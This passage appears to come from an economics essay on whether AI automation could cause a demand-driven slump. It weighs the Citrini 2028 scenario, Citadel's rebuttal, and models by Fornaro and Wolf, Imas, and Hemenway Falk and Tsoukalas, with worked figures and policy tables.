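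The gap comes mostly from differences in method. Moody's estimates each group's saving from Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows, subtracts it from disposable income and treats the remainder as spending. Any error in estimated saving becomes an error in spending. The Bureau asks households what they bought, but its survey picks up less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts (Horwich, 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*). The richest households are also the most reluctant to answer. An experimental official series that adjusts the survey to match the national accounts gives 25.7 percent for 2023.

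The economist Antoine Levy argues that the Moody's figure cannot be right. Most estimates give the top tenth 30 to 37 percent of disposable income, and because high earners save more, their share of spending should be lower still. Zandi concedes that the level is uncertain but defends the upward trend. The trend is also disputed. The experimental series has barely moved since 2000, and economists at the Dallas Fed, using a version of Zandi's method, found that the top fifth's share rose only from 53 percent in the 1990s to about 57 percent in the 2020s. Moody's still sees a widening gap, having found that spending by the bottom 80 percent has grown barely faster than prices since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026).

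Levy's argument about the level of the top tenth's share of spending is persuasive, and the survey's omissions probably make its figure too low, so the true share is likely between 23 and 37 percent. If the top tenth cut its spending by 5 percent, sales would fall by roughly $260 billion a year at the lower figure and $410 billion at the higher one. A single $100,000 salary would not put a household in the top tenth. The workers in the running example are comfortable rather than rich, and automation that reached senior lawyers and executives would put far more spending at risk per job.

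### The multiplier

The $99 billion that households stop spending was income for restaurants, builders and shops, which then pay out less in wages and profits. The people who relied on those payments cut their own spending in turn. The multiplier is the total fall in spending divided by the first fall. If each lost dollar of spending leads to a further cut of k dollars, the rounds add up to:

multiplier = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

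In the simplest textbook case, all income goes to workers and nobody pays tax, so k is the marginal propensity to consume. If k is 0.6, the multiplier would be 2.5, and the $99 billion would grow to almost $250 billion.

Taxes and profits make the multiplier much smaller. Suppose half of each lost dollar of sales comes out of wages and half out of profits, close to the actual split of US income, and keep the other assumptions of the running example. The 50 cents of wages become 35 cents after tax, and workers cut spending by 21 cents. The 50 cents of profit become 40 cents after tax, and owners cut spending by 4 cents. So k is 0.25 and the multiplier is 1.33. The first cut of $99 billion leads to further cuts of about $25 billion, $6 billion and so on, for a total of $132 billion. The total doesn't count anything that owners and AI suppliers do with the money they gain.

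Imports reduce the domestic effect further, because sales lost by a foreign producer cut incomes abroad. Lower interest rates also reduce it if they encourage other people to borrow and spend. The multiplier grows if frightened employees start saving, or if the businesses that lose sales mostly employ people with little money in the bank. The second condition may well hold, because households under pressure cut back on eating out, clothes shopping and entertainment, and the staff in these industries are often young and low-paid. Automation that starts with well-paid office workers could therefore have second-round effects on the groups Patterson identified.

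Households may also cut their spending more in response to lost income when unemployment is high. Sokolova (2022), in *Marginal Propensity to Consume in Recessions*, analysed 1,244 estimates from 40 studies of stimulus cheques and other small payments. The estimated propensity to consume was 4 to 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of unemployment. In the running example, unemployment rises by 1.8 points if none of the displaced workers finds a job. By Sokolova's estimates, that would raise workers' propensity to consume from 0.60 to about 0.68, and the total fall in spending from $132 billion to about $155 billion. These figures are rough because people may respond differently to losing a salary than to receiving a small cheque.

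There is also evidence that household studies overstate the effect on the whole economy. In *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals*, Orchard, Ramey and Wieland (2025) put the high estimates from studies of the 2008 US tax rebates into a standard economic model. In the model, consumption without the rebates would have plunged in spring and summer and mostly recovered in September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. They consider that path implausible. Either the household estimates are too high or something in the wider economy dampens the effect, and in both cases a multiplier calculated directly from those estimates would be too large.

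### Three months or two years

The length of unemployment affects these results more than any reasonable choice of multiplier does. The table below assumes that benefits arrive evenly over the first six months, that new jobs pay as much as the old ones, and that workers always cut spending by 60 cents per dollar of lost disposable income. It measures time from each worker's dismissal and excludes the multiplier.

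| Three million workers, out of work for | Three months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | $75 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Tax no longer due | $22.5 billion | $90 billion | $180 billion |
| Unemployment benefits | $22.5 billion | $45 billion | $45 billion |
| Fall in disposable income | $30 billion | $165 billion | $375 billion |
| Fall in spending | $18 billion | $99 billion | $225 billion |

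Workers who find a job after three months lose a quarter of the year's wages, but their spending falls by less than a fifth as much as it would after a year without work, because benefits cover a larger share of the loss. Even the $18 billion estimate may be too high, since households that expect to be back at work soon have good reason to use their savings. But workers whose new jobs pay less continue to lose some income.

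The two-year figure is probably too low. In the second year there are no regular benefits, so each household is $70,000 short. To cut spending by only 60 percent of that, it would need $28,000 from savings or borrowing, on top of $22,000 in the first year. Few households have $50,000 available, and banks are reluctant to lend to someone who has been out of work for a year. Once savings and credit are gone, households must cut spending by a dollar for each dollar of income they lose. The second-year cut for all three million workers would then be closer to $210 billion than to the $126 billion in the table.

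Some of this spending may not return even after workers regain their wages. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) cites Malmendier and Shen (2024), who found that people who had lived through more unemployment spent less than others in the same current financial position. A worker rehired after two years may also want to rebuild savings and pay off debts before buying another car.

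## Whether an economy can slump while its productivity rises

In the running example, displaced workers spend $99 billion less. Their former employers and the AI suppliers now hold the $300 billion that used to be wages, so total spending falls only if they spend less than $99 billion of it.

Output can fall while productivity rises if hours worked fall enough, because output equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked. If output per hour rises by 7 percent while hours fall by 13 percent, output falls by about 7 percent. In February 2026, investors and economists began publicly debating whether AI could have this effect.

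### A slump imagined for 2028

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. Citrini based it on an idea from the investor Alap Shah and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent by that month, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

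In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and put the savings into more AI, which lets them lay off more. Displaced workers spend less, and people who still have jobs start saving in case they are next. Companies that sell to consumers then earn less and automate further to protect their margins. Ordinary recessions often end by themselves, as when builders stop overbuilding and lower interest rates revive demand. This loop has "no natural brake", because AI keeps getting cheaper and better whatever happens to sales. High earners live on savings for two or three quarters, which hides the damage at first, but the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Losses then spread to company loans, mortgages and tax revenue.

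The post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). The following Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 percent, though WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) also links the falls to new tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

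Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, points out that several companies' share prices fell after the essay mentioned them by name. The essay contained no new facts, so the fall is evidence of little more than investors' nervousness. Smith's more serious complaint is that Citrini uses no explicit macroeconomic model, so readers cannot tell which assumptions make the economy crash.

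The essay's timetable also looks too fast so far. Layoffs begin in early 2026 in the essay, but in July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). The mechanism could still be right if layoffs started later.

### Who receives the lost wages

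Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, replied within two days in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). His argument starts from national accounting. Every sale is spending for the buyer and income for the seller, so measured output always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If AI raises output, at least one of these must rise too, so output cannot surge while total demand collapses.

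The accounting argument is a good answer to "Ghost GDP", one of the essay's best-known phrases, which means output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers. AI services enter GDP because somebody pays for them, and the payment is somebody's income. But GDP eventually falls in the scenario, and output equals spending in a recession as well as in a boom, so the equality doesn't determine how high either will be.

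Flight's argument therefore also depends on the behavioural assumption that owners will spend or invest enough of their gains, or that governments will tax and redistribute them. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) makes a similar case from Say's law, the principle that producing goods generates the income to buy them. The post adds that central banks can still stimulate spending, and that household wealth supports it (called a Pigou effect when falling prices make savings worth more).

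In the running example, owners make $210 billion in extra profit, keep $168 billion of it after tax, and spend about $17 billion of that. The table shows three possible uses of the $90 billion that AI suppliers receive.

| Change in spending in the United States | Suppliers spend all $90 billion at home | Half is saved or goes abroad | None is spent at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | −$99 billion | −$99 billion | −$99 billion |
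| Owners | +$17 billion | +$17 billion | +$17 billion |
| AI suppliers and those they pay | +$90 billion | +$45 billion | $0 |
| Total | +$8 billion | −$37 billion | −$82 billion |

Suppliers and those they pay would have to spend about 91 percent of the $90 billion at home to keep total spending unchanged. With the multiplier of 1.33 from the previous section, the $37 billion shortfall grows to about $50 billion.

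Much of the money could go abroad because Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips. This would reduce demand in the United States but not in the world as a whole, because workers and shareholders in Taiwan would receive the income. In the 2028 scenario, Taiwan and South Korea prosper, while India loses much of its software export business and its currency falls 18 percent in four months.

The effect on demand also depends on the price of AI. CitriniResearch describes a company that cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the lost wages go to AI suppliers, compared with 30 percent in the running example. If suppliers received half of the $300 billion, they would need to spend only 58 percent of it at home to prevent a fall in demand. When AI is cheaper, owners keep more of the money, and they spend the smallest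 share of it on consumption.

Owners save the other $151 billion of their after-tax gain. Buying existing shares would only pass the money to another investor, but new investment would add to demand. Investing about a quarter of these savings in US-made goods and construction would close the $37 billion gap. Whether total spending rises or falls therefore depends mainly on investment and imports.

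Investment has been strong. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and that their demand for components was pushing up prices. Flight puts AI investment at $650 billion in early 2026, or 2 percent of GDP. But investment has to keep rising to offset further falls in consumption. In the 2028 scenario, the largest cloud companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. That is not much more than Flight's figure for 2026, so it would offset only a small part of the growing shortfall in household spending.

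### If prices fall instead

The table assumes that employers keep their savings as profit. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, expects large productivity gains to lower prices, which would leave other Americans with more money to spend. He sees no reason for overall demand to fall unless the people and firms who lose from AI are heavily in debt, and he finds no evidence that they are.

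Lower prices can reverse the result. Suppose employers pass on all $210 billion of their savings and customers spend 60 cents of each dollar they save. Customers would buy $126 billion more goods and services, which is more than the $99 billion that displaced workers cut from their spending, even before AI suppliers spend anything. If suppliers spend half of their revenue at home, employers would need to pass on only about a third of their savings to prevent a fall in demand.

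The essay describes AI agents driving down delivery charges, estate agents' commissions and software prices, but it largely ignores that sellers' losses are savings for their customers. Lower prices do not reduce mortgage payments, however, so they help a household with heavy debts less than one without.

Krugman is less convincing when he treats heavy debt as the only route to a slump. Workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do, so a shift of income from workers to owners can reduce demand even if no one is in debt, provided that prices do not fall and investment does not rise.

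Government borrowing also supports demand in every column of the table. Lost wage taxes and new benefits cost the government $135 billion, but extra profit tax brings in only $42 billion, so its deficit grows by $93 billion. If it cut its own spending by that amount to balance the budget, even the $8 billion rise would become a fall of about $85 billion.

### A model with both a slump and a boom

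Unlike the Citrini essay, *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents an explicit model. Workers make up 90 percent of the model's population and spend all their wages. Capitalists, the other 10 percent, own all the equipment and like holding wealth for its own sake, so they save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. The model has no foreign trade, and its basic version has no taxes or government spending.

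Firms produce by completing many different tasks. Equipment, which includes AI, performs a share J of them and people do the rest. Output Y depends on the amount of equipment K and labour L:

Y = (a × K ÷ J)^J × (b × L ÷ (1 − J))^(1 − J)

Here a measures how productive equipment is at a single task, and b measures how productive workers are. Owners receive the share J of all income and workers receive 1 − J. Advances in AI raise J, and this increases potential output as long as equipment does the newly automated tasks more cheaply than people.

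Money wages adjust slowly in the model, so people who would accept the going wage can still be out of work. Because prices partly follow wages, this slow adjustment also lets the central bank influence the real interest rate (the interest rate after inflation).

Workers spend their whole share, (1 − J) × Y. The remaining output, J × Y, has to go to owners' consumption or to investment. Rearranging gives:

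Y = (owners' consumption + investment) ÷ J

If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, owners' consumption and investment do not change, and output is multiplied by J(old) ÷ J(new). When J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output falls to 0.40 ÷ 0.43, or 93 percent, of its former level.

Suppose output starts at $100. Workers earn and spend $60, and owners and investing firms spend the other $40. After automation, workers would receive $57 of the same $100, while owners and firms still spend $40. Sales therefore fall to $97. Workers receive 57% of that, or about $55, so sales fall again, to about $95. Sales stop falling at about $93, when workers spend $53 and owners and firms still spend $40.

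In this model, owners don't spend more as their share of income grows. Their consumption depends on the interest rate and on the value of their equipment, which in turn depends on the profits it earns. Those profits stay at $40 because owners receive a larger share of a smaller output. Investment also stays the same, because firms can use equipment for more tasks but expect to sell less. The exact offset depends on the equations Fornaro and Wolf chose.

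With their parameter values, employment falls by about 13 percent and output per worker rises by about 7 percent. Each firm has good reason to automate because it lowers its own costs. But it ignores the revenue other firms lose when its former workers buy less, an effect economists call a demand externality. When many firms automate, even some that cut their costs can sell less than before. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

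If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output instead rises by about 10 percent in the long run. Workers receive 57 percent of $110 instead of 60 percent of $100, so their income grows by about 4.5 percent despite their smaller share. Owners also build up nearly a quarter more equipment, which makes much of the extra output possible.

| Long-run change as J rises from 0.40 to 0.43 | Real interest rate fixed | Full employment maintained |
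|---|---|---|
| Output | −7% | +10% |
| Employment | −13% | 0% |
| Workers' total income | −12% | +4.5% |
| Stock of equipment | 0% | +23% |
| Real interest rate | 5.5% throughout | From 5.5% to about 4.7% |

Even in the boom, workers are worse off at first. Their income is about 2 percent lower in the first year because their share of income drops quickly, while firms need years to build the equipment. Investment drives the early growth, and consumption catches up later. Fornaro and Wolf also find that early inflation and the lower bound on interest rates can make full employment hard to maintain, and that employment subsidies can help.

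The paper presents the slump as a warning about passive policy, not as the most likely outcome, and describes its estimate of AI's productivity gains as highly speculative. It also notes that if AI speeds up scientific discovery, better growth prospects could raise investment and owners' consumption.

The 7 percent fall also relies on workers spending every dollar and paying no tax. In the running example, moving a dollar from wages to profits cuts workers' spending by 42 cents and raises owners' spending by 8 cents, before counting unemployment benefits. With a multiplier of 1.33, moving 3 percent of GDP this way would cause a much smaller recession, lowering output by about 1.4 percent if investment did not respond.

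The US labour share has fallen from about 60 to 52.8 percent since the start of the century. The fixed-rate formula implies that this should have reduced output by about 15 percent, but output rose, helped by household borrowing and falling interest rates. The formula is therefore better read as a measure of how much support an economy needs from lower interest rates, borrowing or investment.

Workers may also wait much longer to benefit from a boom than the model suggests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. A similar period would be bad for workers, but it would not be a slump.

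### How extreme the assumptions must be

The economist Alex Imas begins *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, so the island sells 200 items a day although its machines could produce 10,000. The owners already have all the food they want, so they have no reason to build more machines.

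Imas turns the story into a simple model:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

Baseline spending is spending that does not depend on current income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income, and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar, and baseline spending of 38 gives output of 100.

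Imas then supposes the labour share falls to 5 percent. The average propensity falls to 23.5 cents because nearly all income now goes to owners. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only from 38 to 40. Output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, a fall of nearly 48 percent.

The weak response to lower prices matters as much as the collapse in the labour share, the most dramatic assumption. With baseline spending at 40, output falls below 100 once the labour share drops below about 57 percent. If people spent all of the saving from lower prices on buying more, baseline spending would rise to about 54, and the labour share could drop to 37 percent before output shrank.

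This version leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, firms must invest more than half of all output to keep the economy at 100, compared with 15 percent before. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile, output drops to about 37. Weak sales discourage investment, and lower investment reduces sales further.

Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink. People are likely to keep some jobs that require physical presence or trust. Owners may want things that do not yet exist, such as treatments that extend life, and may invest in producing them. Governments would probably act before output fell far. Imas still expects weaker demand to keep growth below some of the more optimistic forecasts.

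This is a persuasive case against a 48 percent collapse, but it does not rule out an ordinary recession. Flight also overstates the case against a slump by arguing that a lasting fall in demand would require near-total replacement of labour. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a three-percentage-point rise in the capital share is enough to cause one if the real interest rate stays fixed.

An earlier paper, Gries and Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (2020), makes the more moderate claim that AI can slow growth, rather than reduce output. In its model, firms cannot count on selling everything they can produce. When AI replaces labour easily, income shifts away from workers, demand weakens and growth slows even though technology has improved.

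### Output can fall without weak demand

Too little saving can also reduce output. Imas summarises "Robots Are Us", a model by the economist Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, young people save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings pay for the economy's equipment. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer new programmers and wages eventually fall. Young people then save less, and the stock of equipment shrinks.

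In one simulation of Benzell's model, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. Wages drop by 25 percent and the stock of equipment by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Extra saving therefore helps in this model, whereas it causes the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's. Each period in Benzell's model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to respond.

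Output can even fall in a perfectly competitive economy where firms sell everything they make and wages adjust freely. Suppose the economy has a fixed amount of equipment. Firms can use it alongside workers or in fully automated production:

output with workers = √(equipment × labour)

automated output = A × equipment

Once automation is productive enough, firms start moving equipment from the old method to the automated one. The remaining workers have less equipment to use, so their wages fall. Some people then stop working because they would rather live on savings, benefits or a partner's income.

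Suppose the share of available hours that people work is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest wage they would accept to the actual wage. At first, the wage is twice that minimum, so people work half of their available hours. By the time automation is about 40 percent more productive than when firms first adopted it, wages have fallen by 29 percent and hours by 41 percent. Output is nearly 9 percent lower because the machines do not yet make up for the lost labour. Output then recovers, and it reaches its old level when automation's productivity has doubled and the last worker has left. Beyond that point, better automation always raises output.

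Stimulus cheques would do little to prevent this fall in output, since the economy has no shortage of customers. More equipment would help, and higher profits would give owners a reason to buy it, but the model keeps the amount of equipment fixed. The model also assumes that when wages fall, hours worked fall by a larger percentage, a much stronger response than most studies find. Such a fall in output is therefore possible in theory but unlikely to be large in practice.

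### Which assumptions separate the answers

| Case | Main assumption | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Owners, investors or governments spend the income that workers lose | Rises |
| Fornaro and Wolf, full employment | The central bank can change interest rates enough to keep everyone in work | Rises 10% |
| Fornaro and Wolf, fixed real interest rate | Owners' consumption and investment do not increase | Falls 7% |
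| Imas, extreme case | Owners have nearly all they want and do not invest their savings | Falls 48% |
| Competitive economy with fixed equipment | Many people stop working as wages fall | Falls up to 9%, then rises |

Citrini and Citadel disagree mostly about whether other spending replaces workers' lost consumption. Productivity growth makes this replacement possible by creating profits to invest or by lowering prices, but does not guarantee it. A slump is much more likely when companies keep their savings without investing them and interest rates cannot fall enough to change that.

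Even if the long-run result is a boom, an economy could go through a slump first. Laid-off workers cut spending within months, while lower interest rates can take a year or more to have their full effect and a new power station takes several years to build. In Fornaro and Wolf's fixed-rate case, about half of the fall in output comes in the first year. Some households would miss loan payments during the slump.

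## Why competing firms may automate more than suits them

In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, each firm cuts its own costs and ignores the sales that other firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that managers would not hold back even if they saw the slump coming. The firms in their model know exactly how layoffs reduce spending, and still automate past the point that would maximise their joint profit. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees in this Marx's old idea that competition pushes firms into choices that are rational for each but undermine the economy they all rely on.

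### What a firm saves and what it loses

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product at the same price. Each task needs either one worker, at wage w, or AI, at cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Integrating AI also costs money, and each further task costs more to integrate than the last. The hardest task costs k, and one halfway up the scale costs half of k.

Laid-off workers replace part of their income through new jobs or benefits. They would have spent only part of the rest on this product. For each automated task, the firms together therefore lose sales of:

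ℓ = share of income spent on the product × (1 − share of lost income replaced) × w

Because the firms split the market equally, the one that automates bears only ℓ ÷ N of this loss. Its rivals bear the rest, which is the demand externality. A firm stops automating when the next task would cost more to integrate than the firm itself gains, so it chooses:

share of tasks automated = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

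To maximise their joint profit, the firms would have to count the whole loss:

best share for joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

In one illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume seven firms and AI that costs 30 percent of the wage, as in the running example. For a job paying $100,000, the saving s is $70,000. Laid-off workers replace 30 percent of their income and would have spent half of the lost $70,000 on the product, so the lost spending ℓ is $35,000. The hardest task costs $100,000 to integrate.

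A firm that automates one task saves $70,000 and loses $5,000 of its own sales, so it automates every task that costs less than $65,000 to integrate, or 65 percent of them. Each task it automates also reduces its six rivals' combined sales by $30,000. If firms took their rivals' losses into account, they would automate only 35 percent of tasks. Workers' total income falls by about 46 percent if firms ignore those losses and 25 percent if they count them.

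### Why foresight does not help

A firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, although their choices affect its profit. Suppose all seven firms promise to stop at 35 percent, which would raise each firm's profit by $6.13 for every $100 it used to pay in wages. If one firm breaks the promise and automates 65 percent, it gains $10.63, while each of the others gains only $4.63. If the other six have already gone to 65 percent, a firm loses $2.88 by staying at 35 percent but gains $1.63 by joining them. Automating 65 percent is more profitable in both cases, so better forecasts would not change the decision.

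A monopolist would not overshoot, because it has no rivals to bear the lost sales.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Rise in joint profit per $100 of former wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | About zero |

Seven firms miss out on nearly three-quarters of the profit that automation could have brought them, but they still earn slightly more than before they automated.

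Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excess automation should be worst in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI. This depends on workers spending their wages in the industry that employs them. Laid-off accountants buy very little accounting, so even a monopoly accounting firm would ignore most of the lost sales, because they would fall on grocers and landlords. Workers would spend half their income in one market only if that market covered most consumer goods, and it would then contain so many firms that none would bear a noticeable share of the loss. When losses are spread this widely, excess automation could be greater, as they point out, but the number of competitors within one industry would matter much less.

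### When automation leaves firms worse off than before

If integration cost nothing, each firm would automate either everything or nothing. Automation would then reduce the firms' joint profit only if the sales lost per job, ℓ, exceeded the saving, s. With ℓ at $35,000, that would happen only if AI cost more than $65,000 to do a $100,000 job. If AI cost $30,000, the firms would gain $35,000 per job even after the lost sales, so full automation would also be their best joint choice.

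When AI costs $80,000 and saves only $20,000 per job, competing firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by automating, whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if none did.

| Choice of the seven firms | Change in profit per job |
|---|---|
| All keep their workers | $0 |
| One automates alone | +$15,000 for that firm, −$5,000 for each rival |
| All automate | −$15,000 each |
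| Six automate, one keeps its workers | −$10,000 for each of the six, −$30,000 for the seventh |

This trap exists when AI costs between $65,000 and $95,000. Above $95,000 no firm automates, and below $65,000 they all gain from automating. Since AI tends to get cheaper, its cost might pass through this range quickly.

Integration costs greatly widen the range of AI costs at which automation leaves firms worse off. In the illustration, seven firms end up worse off than before automation whenever AI costs between $35,000 and $95,000. They spend heavily to automate difficult tasks, partly to save money at their rivals' expense. At 65 percent automation, integration takes up $21 of every $100 of former wages. The strength of the result therefore depends on k, which the illustration sets to a convenient round number rather than an estimate.

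### Which remedies change the decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies against this one problem. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Best share for joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises replaced income from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% |
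| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Four firms agree to limit automation | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| Tax of $30,000 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, employed or not. It raises each firm's sales by an amount that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same. It can even make the problem worse if the extra sales attract new firms, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales lost when it automates. A tax on profits doesn't change a firm's choice either. If the tax is 20 percent, the firm keeps 80 percent of its profit however much it automates, so the level of automation that earns the most before tax also earns the most after tax.

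Retraining narrows the gap mostly by making more automation desirable, because workers who find good new jobs keep buying. The share that firms automate rises from 65 to 67 percent, while the best share rises from 35 to 50 percent. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little, since most of the extra sales would go to rivals. *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a blog post critical of the model, raises this possibility as an objection. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also discuss it but consider it unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses.

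Giving workers shares returns some profit to people who spend it. The effect is small, and firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks even if workers received all the profits. Firms would not offer the shares voluntarily, because a firm that gave its workers a dollar would get back only about 7 cents in sales. An agreement between firms helps only as far as its members keep to it, and each could profit by cheating.

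The tax works because it charges a firm for the $30,000 in sales that its rivals lose. Whether firms benefit depends on who gets the revenue. If the government returns it to all firms equally, each gains the full $6.13 per $100 of former wages. If firms get nothing back, they end up $4.38 worse off than before they automated. Spending the revenue on displaced workers could support sales and, if retraining succeeds, reduce the tax needed later.

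Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result against a basic income does not apply to every design, and a payment only to displaced workers would replace a larger share of lost income. They also expect a basic income to outrank a tax if AI ends up doing almost all work, because a tax would then have little automation left to prevent and a basic income paid from profits would matter more. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax* (Santens, 2026) accepts the tax but disagrees with their treatment of basic income. It would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers.

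### Testing the assumptions

The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' product, but relaxing this assumption changes little in the worked case. Firms would automate 64.5 percent of tasks if owners spent 10 cents of each dollar of profit on the product, and 61 percent if they spent 50 cents. The money paid to AI suppliers matters more. The model treats this money and integration spending as lost to the market, although both are somebody's income. If half of the $30,000 paid for each task came back as sales, ℓ would fall to $20,000 and the best share of tasks to automate would rise from 35 to 50 percent.

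Falling wages reduce automation, but firms still automate too much unless wages fall to the cost of AI, which would impoverish the workers who kept their jobs. At a wage of $60,000, with the other figures unchanged, firms would automate 27 percent of tasks, while the best share would be 9 percent. Allowing new firms to enter does not solve the problem either, and often makes it worse by dividing the market further.

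In an extension of the model, more productive AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them as a group. If AI produces more per task than a worker, a firm that automates can take customers from its rivals. When all firms automate, their market shares stay the same, but they have all paid for the extra automation. A higher tax is then needed to prevent it.

This result also shows a weakness in how the model measures harm. In the model, firms always sell everything they make, so weaker demand lowers prices but never leaves goods unsold. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in dollars, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices, and they acknowledge that this understates the benefits of more productive AI. They therefore find that workers and owners both lose money income, but some workers who keep their jobs could still buy more than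 before.

The most serious objection concerns interest rates, which the model leaves out. In an economy without other obstacles, rates would fall until someone borrowed and spent the extra money that owners save. Firms that sell to ordinary households might still lose customers, but other firms would gain them, and total demand would hold up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this argument. They defend the tax for cases where rates are already near zero, or where displaced workers cannot borrow against future earnings. Their abstract makes a much stronger claim, presenting the tax as the remedy without either condition. While a central bank has room to cut rates, the model gives little reason to tax automation for the sake of demand.

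Recent evidence does not show firms in the trap either. The sign of it would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. US profits have instead reached a record share of the economy. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 but cited AI for only about 55,000 of them. They describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a crisis under way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring or firing. Sceptics quoted there think bosses keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. If so, firms are less determined to cut costs than the model assumes.

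### When a firm automates only because others do

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, also link layoffs to lost sales but reach a different conclusion about what firms want. They study service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all already use AI. A firm can keep a team of specialists to work with the AI, which improves quality and leaves a larger margin on each sale, or let AI do most of the work. The team's salaries are a fixed cost, while AI fees vary with the number of orders, so a firm earns more with a team than with automation only if it gets enough orders.

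Both outcomes can sustain themselves, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a firm with a full team pays $300,000 in wages and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees, while an automated firm pays $100,000 and keeps 70 cents. Workers spend half their wages on local services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere.

| | Annual sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
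|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | $1,050,000 | $645,000 | $635,000 |
| All other firms automate | $950,000 | $555,000 | $565,000 |

A firm keeps its team if the others do and automates if they automate. Each firm earns $80,000 more when all keep their teams than when all automate, but once all have automated, none can gain by rebuilding its team alone. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the outcome can depend on expectations. Firms that expect local sales to recover rebuild their teams, while firms with the same workforce that expect sales to fall automate further.

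The problem is then easier to fix with policy. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax is needed for as long as displaced workers' lost income is not replaced. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms can pay firms that keep teams, much as carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments need no public money and stop once teams have been rebuilt, because firms then want to keep them. If too few teams survive, however, rebuilding is not worth the expense, and the best policy is to let automation continue.

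This mechanism is more convincing for a city than for a country. A city's AI fees leave the region, whereas much of that money would become someone else's income within the United States as a whole. A city also has no central bank of its own to cut interest rates. Local ownership doesn't remove the trap, and can make it more likely, because automated firms still send more of each dollar to the outside supplier. The argument also requires specialists to add enough quality to earn a higher margin, which may stop being true as AI improves.

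### Who owns the machines and who can borrow

In two other models, the problem arises outside the product market. In *The Demand Externality of Automation* (May 2026), Bayraktar found that firms could automate too much if a few people owned the gains and the losses fell on households with little wealth. With broad ownership and strong productivity growth, automation raised output and consumption. Ownership matters in the model because domestic households can spend or invest their share of the profit from automation, while the rest leaves the household sector.

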